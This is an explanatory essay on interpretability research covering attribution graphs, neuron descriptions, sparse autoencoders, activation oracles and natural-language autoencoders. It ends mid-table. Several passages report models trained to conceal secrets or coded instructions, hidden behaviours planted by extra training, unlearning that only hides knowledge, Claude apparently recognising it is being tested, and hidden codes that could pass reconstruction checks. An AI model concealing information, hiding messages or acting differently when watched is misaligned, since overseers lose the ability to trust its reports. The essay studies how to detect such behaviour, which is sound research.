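Attention heads are awkward units of analysis for a larger model, where one head may serve many functions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, instead describes the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms of learned features. An attribution graph shows how these features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

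Anthropic's researchers first built a substitute for Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's neuron layers using a small number of active features from a list of 30 million. It does this imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms equal to whatever the substitute gets wrong, and they fix the attention at its values in the real model. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

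With attention fixed, the total input to a feature $t$ is a simple sum:

$$\text{input}_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, word or error term and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. A program then discards the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the answer.

Up to this point, anyone with the same model, transcoder and settings would get the same graph. People carry out most of the remaining steps. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin", the researchers labelled each important feature after examining texts that strongly activated it. They grouped several features that respond to Texas in different contexts as "Texas", and made other groups for the idea of a capital and for saying "Austin". The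 simplified graph shows Dallas leading to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together leading to Austin. It also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reason in two steps and take a shortcut at the same time.

The researchers tested the grouping in the real model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features instead, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas group represents the state, but weaker evidence for the group's exact boundaries, because a slightly different selection of features might have produced the same answer.

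The exact match between the substitute and Haiku is no evidence, because the error terms guarantee it. An error term has arrows going out but none coming in, so it shows that something the features missed affected the answer, but not what it was or where it came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends that researchers who build circuits from a transcoder also check the transcoder's fidelity.

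A graph that fixes the attention also leaves out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, which is the main thing to explain in GPT-2's name task. It could show information passing from "Mary" to the output, but not how the model detects and suppresses the repeated name. That mechanism is most of what Wang and colleagues discovered.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas prompt was therefore chosen partly because its graph made sense. The one-quarter figure also reflects how often the researchers felt they had learned something. The program still produced graphs for the other prompts, but the researchers couldn't turn them into explanations they found satisfying.

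## Whether single neurons in large language models can be described in words

Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku consist of learned features because most researchers had given up on describing single neurons. In late 2026, researchers at the AI startup Goodfire and at Anthropic argued that this was premature. The Goodfire team also tested written descriptions of neurons by checking predictions made from them, without asking anyone whether the descriptions sounded right.

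### Why neurons looked unreadable

The most famous unreadable neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models also seemed to be full of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14 on a rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, recalls both results in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

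OpenAI's project used language models in place of human raters. A model given only the written explanation of a neuron predicted the neuron's activation on each word of a text, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also describes two older methods. The most common is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits them. The other uses inputs labelled for the concept the explanation names, and divides the number that both activate the neuron and contain the concept by the number that do at least one of these.

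These methods can disagree sharply. Suppose unit 87 is active on 100 photographs in a collection, 400 photographs show fingers, and 80 belong to both groups. Fingers appear in 80% of the photographs that activate the unit, so people who saw only those would probably approve the label. But the overlap score is

$$\frac{80}{100+400-80} \approx 0.19,$$

because the unit ignores most of the fingers in the collection.

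The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Two neurons can hold three features, for example, if each feature is a direction in a plane and the directions are 120° apart:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

To read a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the feature's two coordinates and adds the results. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which the next step turns into zero. The network can therefore read all three features correctly when they appear one at a time. If A and B appear together, they interfere with each other and both readings fall to 0.5. With thousands of neurons, there is room for far more directions that barely interfere. However, sharing neurons among features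 makes individual neurons hard to interpret. In this example, the second neuron's activation goes up for B and down for C, although B and C may have nothing in common.

The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is only one possible cause of it. If one neuron represents $x + y$ and another represents $x - y$, both respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the network has as many neurons as features.

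### Sparse autoencoders and their controls

If superposition is the cause, researchers have to recover the features before they can study them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of activations $h$, as closely as it can, as a sum of features:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$, which is never negative, is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

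$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. A popular alternative called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ most active features.

Many of the resulting features are easy to name, which helped make the method popular. But if they are the model's own features, a second autoencoder trained on the same data should find them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by changing only the random numbers that set an autoencoder's initial weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starting points. Autoencoders with the penalty term were more consistent across starting points than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose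 conclude that researchers should treat the features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

Later work suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it seems from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely it was that a feature similar to each original one would appear in a new autoencoder. The features likely to reappear carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

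Some unstable features also belong to a stable group. Suppose a model stores a city's position in two dimensions. One autoencoder might learn a feature for how far north the city is and another for how far east, while a second autoencoder might learn features for its position along two diagonals. The individual features would differ, but both pairs would lie in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model whose true features they knew, and showed that autoencoders can recover the right group without recovering the individual features in it.

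Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights control to sparse autoencoders. Automated scoring rated features from untrained transformers about as interpretable as features from trained ones. The activations of a random network still depend on the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "Colorado" even in a network that has learned nothing about Colorado. A readable feature may therefore reflect the text and reveal very little about what the model does with it.

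Autoencoders also fail to capture everything in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced the activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq suggested that few people outside the field noticed because papers reported the increase in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computing power when it is already low.

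Studying neurons directly avoids all of these problems. Neurons are parts of the model, so there is no second network to retrain and no reconstruction error. But it is unclear whether anyone can say what individual neurons do.

### The case for going back to neurons

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that the field, himself included, misread its standard examples. According to *Media Monitor*, a news summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. In another example, a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published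 circuit with the right structure.

Almost any two things have something in common, so it's easy to find a shared property once you know which things a neuron responds to. But the V-shape explanation can be tested, because if it's right, the neuron should respond to a V with no cat or car in sight and respond less to a cat photographed from behind.

Cammarata's retrained networks are better evidence than his second look at old ones. When he first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each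 kind. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share one, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures.

That result is some evidence because it could have gone the other way. But Cammarata was the judge of which neurons were easy to interpret. A more formal comparison, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that in AlexNet, another image classifier, neurons were both less complete and less interpretable as units than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits, so each finding may be right about its own network.

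He explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that, and so on during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The mixture looks odd in the finished neuron, but each step makes sense to someone who followed the training. If this is typical, the things a neuron detects are connected by how it developed, even when they seem unrelated.

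For language models, Cammarata offers a rough audit of Qwen3-32B. The neurons in most recent language models multiply two weighted totals:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x).$$

SiLU is a smooth function that reduces very negative totals almost to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. Cammarata therefore counts each sign, or "pole", of a neuron separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

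Cammarata admits that the figures depend on what counts as one concept. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Someone has to decide how weak an activation can be and still count, and whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept or two. He doesn't think the exact number matters much. He had removed it from the essay, but put it back when early reviewers felt lost without one.

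The 90% figure therefore isn't checkable by the standards of this field's other numbers, since two careful auditors could examine the same neurons and get different results. The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress either, because OpenAI's project scored how well explanations predicted activations, while the audit counted jobs in a different model. A blind test would help. An auditor could mix pairs of passages that activate the same neuron with pairs taken from different neurons, and ask readers to pick out the related pairs. If readers found connections in most of the mismatched pairs too, the judgment that a neuron has "one main job" would mean very little.

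### Descriptions tested by prediction

The companion paper relies much less on that kind of judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each word to only a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. The team, which includes Cammarata, looked for three problems that could make neurons unsuitable as units of analysis: the neurons might have no identifiable role on their own, respond to too wide a range of inputs for a short description, or be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict their activations.

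They first asked how much of a neuron's activity a description has to cover. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description that covers only strong activations therefore covers most of what a neuron contributes. But Bushnaq's warning about linear scales applies here too, since a 2.9% rise in a good model's loss can represent a lot of training.

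They then sorted each neuron's strong activations into "modes". Two activations belong to the same mode if similar earlier neurons caused them and similar later neurons used them, regardless of whether a person would see the texts as related. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Experiments on the network can determine much of whether two activations share a mode, which is better than relying on a person to judge whether topics such as steam engines and the *Titanic* belong together, although someone still has to choose how similar two sets of connections must be.

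In the final step, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short English descriptions of them. A separate language model, the judge, then had to use these descriptions.

In the detection test, the judge reads a description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire. It was right 95% of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. This result doesn't depend on anyone finding the description plausible, but random text is an easy comparison. If those passages have nothing to do with the American West, "Colorado", "US states" and "the Rocky Mountains" will look like equally good descriptions of the same neuron. Telling them apart requires closer comparisons, such as passages about Utah.

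This problem is more serious when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In a million passages, the judge will correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950. About 98% of its flags will be false, even though the description will still score 95% for accuracy.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) shows how to find harder comparisons for image classifiers. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, the method finds a similar image that activates it only weakly. A model that takes images as input then describes what appears in the first group but not the second. For unit 87, a good comparison image might show an angler in gloves or a bare arm holding a fish. If the unit doesn't respond to the bare arm, "skin" is the wrong label. Random photographs would show this less efficiently.

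Judges can also pick up clues unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines tests of descriptions for sparse autoencoder features. Some test passages consisted of four snippets stitched together, with the feature's strongest activation at the centre of each. A rule that guessed the centres without using the description scored 0.496, while the language model using the description scored 0.476, and only 0.330 on natural passages. Detection scores depended much more on the descriptions. The model averaged about 80% accuracy with the right descriptions, but only 50%, the level of chance, when the experimenters shuffled the descriptions among the features. Shuffling is very easy, and it shows whether a score depends on the description at all.

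Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is more demanding. The judge predicts a neuron's activation word by word wherever the neuron is strongly active. The experimenters switch the neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put the judge's values in place of the real ones. The score is the share of the damage that this repairs, out of the most that could be repaired:

$$\frac{\text{loss with the neuron off} - \text{loss with simulated values}}{\text{loss with the neuron off} - \text{lowest loss attainable in the test}}.$$

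The simulated values recovered 73% of the recoverable increase in loss. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 10 units, and at most 8 of these were recoverable, the simulated values would recover about 5.8.

This improves on OpenAI's correlation score because it weighs each error by its consequences. A wrong guess counts heavily where the next word depends on the neuron, and not at all where the model hardly uses it. The test would miss a neuron's behaviour at weaker activations and the effect of simulating many neurons at once. Errors that are harmless in one neuron can add up over thousands, as Gross and colleagues found when they tried to bound the small errors in a much simpler network.

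In the third test, a model uses the description to write new text that activates the neuron. The best of these texts produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This would be very hard to do with a wrong description, but an incomplete one could pass easily. For example, a writer who knew only that the Colorado neuron responds to Colorado could activate it as strongly as anyone, without ever discovering that it also responds to tornadoes.

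The detection test should catch descriptions that leave out a common trigger, and the text-writing test should catch those that miss the strongest one, so passing both is better evidence than passing only one. None of the three tests involves a human reader. A person could presumably use the descriptions because they are in English, but a language model may know things about Colorado that most people don't. The Oxford-led survey's test of human predictions would address whether the descriptions make neurons intelligible to people.

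### What neurons write

The simulation test also covers only part of what a neuron does. Once a neuron has computed its activation $a$ for a word, it adds $a\,w$ to the model's list of numbers for that word, where $w$ is a fixed list that belongs to the neuron. The simulation takes $w$ from the model, so the judge could predict every activation perfectly without knowing what the neuron contributes.

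In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron contributes when it fires, using the J-lens, a tool that translates a direction inside a model into words. One of their neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by those two inputs, the neuron would seem polysemantic. An earlier automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

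In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, though researchers had worried that each layer might use its own code. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. However, the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to that fact.

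The 1% figure depends on what counts as unrelated, just as Cammarata's 90% depends on what counts as one thing. The choice of question may matter more than the threshold. For example, a careful auditor who examined what triggers the John neuron would record two unrelated functions, while an auditor who examined its output would record only one.

Shone and Dunlap test practical uses of neurons in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they output generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that other people had hidden in a model through extra training, and helped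 show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, seem only to hide it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computations takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. On one grammar task, they could control the model's behaviour with about 100 neurons, which a person could read through in an afternoon.

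### Whether readable parts add up to an understood whole

Cammarata's essay drew praise and some sharp replies, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

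All of these replies came before the November papers. Tigges and colleagues have now tested their descriptions, which somewhat weakens Potts's first complaint but not the others. Hilton could be right that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models even if 90% of neuron poles are readable, as one audit found. A label for a neuron doesn't explain how the neuron computes its activation, or how the model combines it with everything else. Hilton's organisation, ARC, could read five of the 16 neurons in one small network but still could not calculate the network's accuracy from its weights.

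Lindsey describes the long-standing aim of Anthropic's interpretability team as decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The neuron papers have made good progress on finding interpretable components, but describing their interactions gets harder as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how much harder by finding how many neurons each of 23 models needs on a typical token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues' experiment.

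| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the amount a reader has to take in depends on the number of neurons, not the share. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions for one token would total nearly three million words, the length of about thirty novels.

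The study also raises a doubt about the 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues left alone one expert that processes every word. With that expert included, their model needs 12% to 18% of its active neurons, depending on how they are ranked, instead of about 8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar words. The study has not yet repeated that check on the model Goodfire used or run its planned test of the 90% figure.

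Answering a narrow question, such as why a model chose a plural verb, doesn't require thirty novels' worth of neuron descriptions, and Arora and colleagues' 100 neurons may be enough. The hope that such answers will add up to an account of the whole model depends on a further assumption, often called the strong feature hypothesis.

The weaker version of this claim is well supported. Many properties of a text correspond to particular directions or neurons inside a model, and researchers can find them. According to the strong version, the model's entire computation consists of such features, and a person could understand the meaning of each one separately. A large enough catalogue of features would then describe the model completely. Few researchers would defend the strong version if asked, but some plans for AI safety depend on it, such as the plan to list every feature in a model and check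 whether any is dangerous.

A catalogue of a model's features can be too detailed as well as too short. A model that handles three colours and three shapes might combine six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A catalogue with room for more entries might list all nine coloured shapes separately. It would describe each input more exactly, but a reader would miss the interesting fact that the model treats colour and shape as independent.

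Some parts of a model may have no meaning that can be found in the text that activates them. If a model contained a counter that tracked how many times a step had run, a researcher could read thousands of passages that activated it without finding anything they shared, because the counter makes sense only as part of the procedure that uses it. Tigges and colleagues are right to trace what drives each neuron and what uses its output. A label can also leave out how a neuron works. Calling one an "Arabic neuron" doesn't explain how it recognises Arabic, and a neuron that checks for Arabic letters is very different from one that responds to the grammar.

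The main difficulty with describing single neurons is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store in any one place. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A satellite navigation system that compares thousands of routes may steer drivers away from a certain bridge every Friday, though no component represents the rule "avoid the bridge on Fridays". An engineer could label every component correctly and still not learn this until the system planned a Friday route. Similarly, a neuron that responds to deception would be evidence that a model represents deception, but failing to find one would not show that the model is honest.

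How well the descriptions work also depends on the texts used to test them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen. Ordinary text contains few such situations, so an average over it reveals little about them. In a more relevant test, agents would write descriptions from everyday passages, and a judge would use those descriptions to predict neurons' activations on prompts that had already led a model to misbehave.

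## Models trained to describe activations in plain language

Since late 2025, several teams have trained language models to take in another model's activations and describe them in ordinary English. The teams are trying to find out directly what a model was doing at one word of one conversation, which is hard to learn from thirty novels' worth of neuron descriptions. Almost anyone can read the new descriptions, but they are harder to check because the model that writes them is as opaque as the model it describes.

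### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use that name for a language model trained to answer questions about activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. A researcher runs the target on some text and records its activations at one layer, which gives a list of numbers $v_i$ for each word. The oracle then receives a prompt containing the layer's number, a row of placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's processing, the researcher adds each recorded list to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

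$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

Here $\|h_i\|$ is the size of $h_i$, so the formula makes the added vector as large as $h_i$. The oracle processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

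They then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. In a task called Taboo, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the ordinary version of the model, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed coded instructions and concealed them, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It equalled or beat the earlier interpretability methods on all four tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. Some of the other methods were very simple, such as writing the beginning of a user's message, "The secret is", and letting the model finish it.

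An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything about the target's processing. Activations preserve much of the text that produced them, so an oracle may roughly reconstruct that text and answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on a common kind of test, a language model that saw only the text did at least as well as methods of this type.

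The secret words and facts about invented people both avoid this problem because they appear nowhere in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, recorded activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the openly available models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The openly available models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so an oracle is useful mainly when asking the model directly doesn't work.

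An oracle usually answers even when it lacks the information. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes answers too vague to be wrong, and confident inventions when the questioner asks for specifics. Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, sampled ten answers to each Taboo question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Out of 1,000 questions, this would leave 194 answers, about 183 of them right. Without the filter, 466 of the 1,000 answers would be right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also found agreement between samples informative, but the confidence an oracle stated when asked gave no useful signal.

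Results also depend on how the answers are scored. On one yes-or-no task, Bauer and colleagues' baseline oracle scored 50%, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in a true case than in a false one 83% of the time.

An activation oracle's failure to name a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports oracles that failed to name a concept that a simple linear method could still find. The oracles were usually confident when they failed.

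### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, and for most of what an activation encodes nobody has an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to score descriptions without one. Their method uses two more copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short English text, and the reconstructor reads only that text and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activation. The score is

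$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of }\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Training makes the reconstructor more accurate and rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8. Chalnev, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, arrived at almost the same method independently, and found that simple linear probes always classified texts better because so much is lost in the English.

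The score is a real check because anyone with the networks can compute it, whether or not they find the text convincing, and text that is the same for every activation scores zero at best. But text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries that Claude had written, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

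Even a fluent text could carry a hidden code, for example in the order of its points or the choice between "big" and "large". The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the exact wording carries little of the information.

A code based on meaning would pass those tests. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a story about a lighthouse" whenever the text is about tax law, and the reconstructor has learned to read that phrase as tax law. The reconstruction would score very well, and it would score just as well if the phrase were translated into French. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point that a good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that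 the text describes the activation truly.

Zhang and Turner ran an experiment similar to the lighthouse case in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They asked Claude for deliberately false summaries, used these for the first stage of training, and then rewarded reconstruction as usual.

| Starting summaries | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims before reward training | Plausible claims after |
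|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two scores are almost the same, although one set of texts is nearly all false. Part of the reason may be harmless, since even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the part of the summaries about the ending scored 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could decode. In a milder experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every starting summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and reward training removed it within 100 steps. The reward evidently discourages unnecessary text much more than it discourages false claims.

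Their target was a small model, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does better. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look in its descriptions for themes and for claims that recur at several neighbouring words.

They also found that false claims stayed about equally common throughout training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, in all three models they trained. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, and the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. This figure somewhat overstates the errors, because a correct report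 of a rhyme the model was planning would also count as unsupported. But many of the claims are plainly wrong, such as invented names. Another language model could still use the same descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

The score can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this down to "east or west". The reconstructor must still output one vector of length 1. If it chooses east, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is 2. Any choice without the description also averages 2, so the description doesn't improve the score. Lek and colleagues' alternative also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation. If the blurred copy points north-east, the reconstructor can combine it with "east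 or west" to choose east. With this change, the descriptions kept much of their usefulness, and unsupported claims grew more slowly.

### Where the words come from

The essay that warned of task scores replacing understanding uses these autoencoders as its main example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words, and that the verbaliser could draw its own inferences and "describe structure that is not actually present". The verbaliser might therefore write that a model suspects it is being tested when the activation encodes no such suspicion. The essay concludes that the method gives no real understanding of the model and may also fail as a safety monitor.

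This objection applies to the method's most striking result. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports that the descriptions indicated Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. However, the activation might encode only that the text looks like a benchmark problem, and the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, could infer from this that Claude is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the verbaliser sees one activation instead of the whole text, but they offer the argument as speculation.

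They tested whether the words depend on the activation. When they pushed the target model's activations toward a direction associated with being tested, the descriptions mentioned tests more often, and when they pushed the other way, less often. More realistic prompts also tended to reduce the mentions. This partly answers the objection, since changing a known part of the activation changed the words. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would give the same results, and the experiments so far don't rule this out.

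Another experiment used an edited description to change Claude's output. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited the related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to Claude's own activation, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

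This shows that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into an effective intervention. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because the added difference comes entirely from the two texts. That difference might have pushed Claude toward "mouse" even if Claude had planned no rhyme. The description also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt, and the experiment did not reveal this error.

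### Reading words with the J-lens

Anthropic's J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons write, needs no second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, explains how it works. A language model ends its computation by multiplying its last activation by a fixed table $W$, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. To read an earlier layer $\ell$, one has to know how a small change in that layer's activation would affect the last layer, at the same word and at later ones. Anthropic's researchers calculated these effects as derivatives and averaged them over many positions in 1,000 texts:

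$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

The reading for an activation $h$ is the list of words with the highest scores in $WJ_\ell h$ (this formula omits a rescaling step). In a single text, an activation may make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts picks out the words that such an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

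For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the reading in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the activation that lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

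Swaps deserve some suspicion because Sutter and colleagues controlled a verb's number by swapping the subject's gender. The J-lens is less prone to such accidents because its directions come from an average over ordinary text, and nobody trained them to make swaps succeed. But these directions affect the output by construction, so the "ant" direction might already contain some "6". If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth, but the animal swap worked in earlier layers. Swapping "France" for "China" also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as it should if the direction represents the country. But over a larger set of such questions, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

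The J-space is the set of activations that one can build by adding together a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, in positive amounts. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To test how much it matters, the researchers built directions, without using the J-lens, for the unspoken steps in 90 questions. They then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder.

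| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
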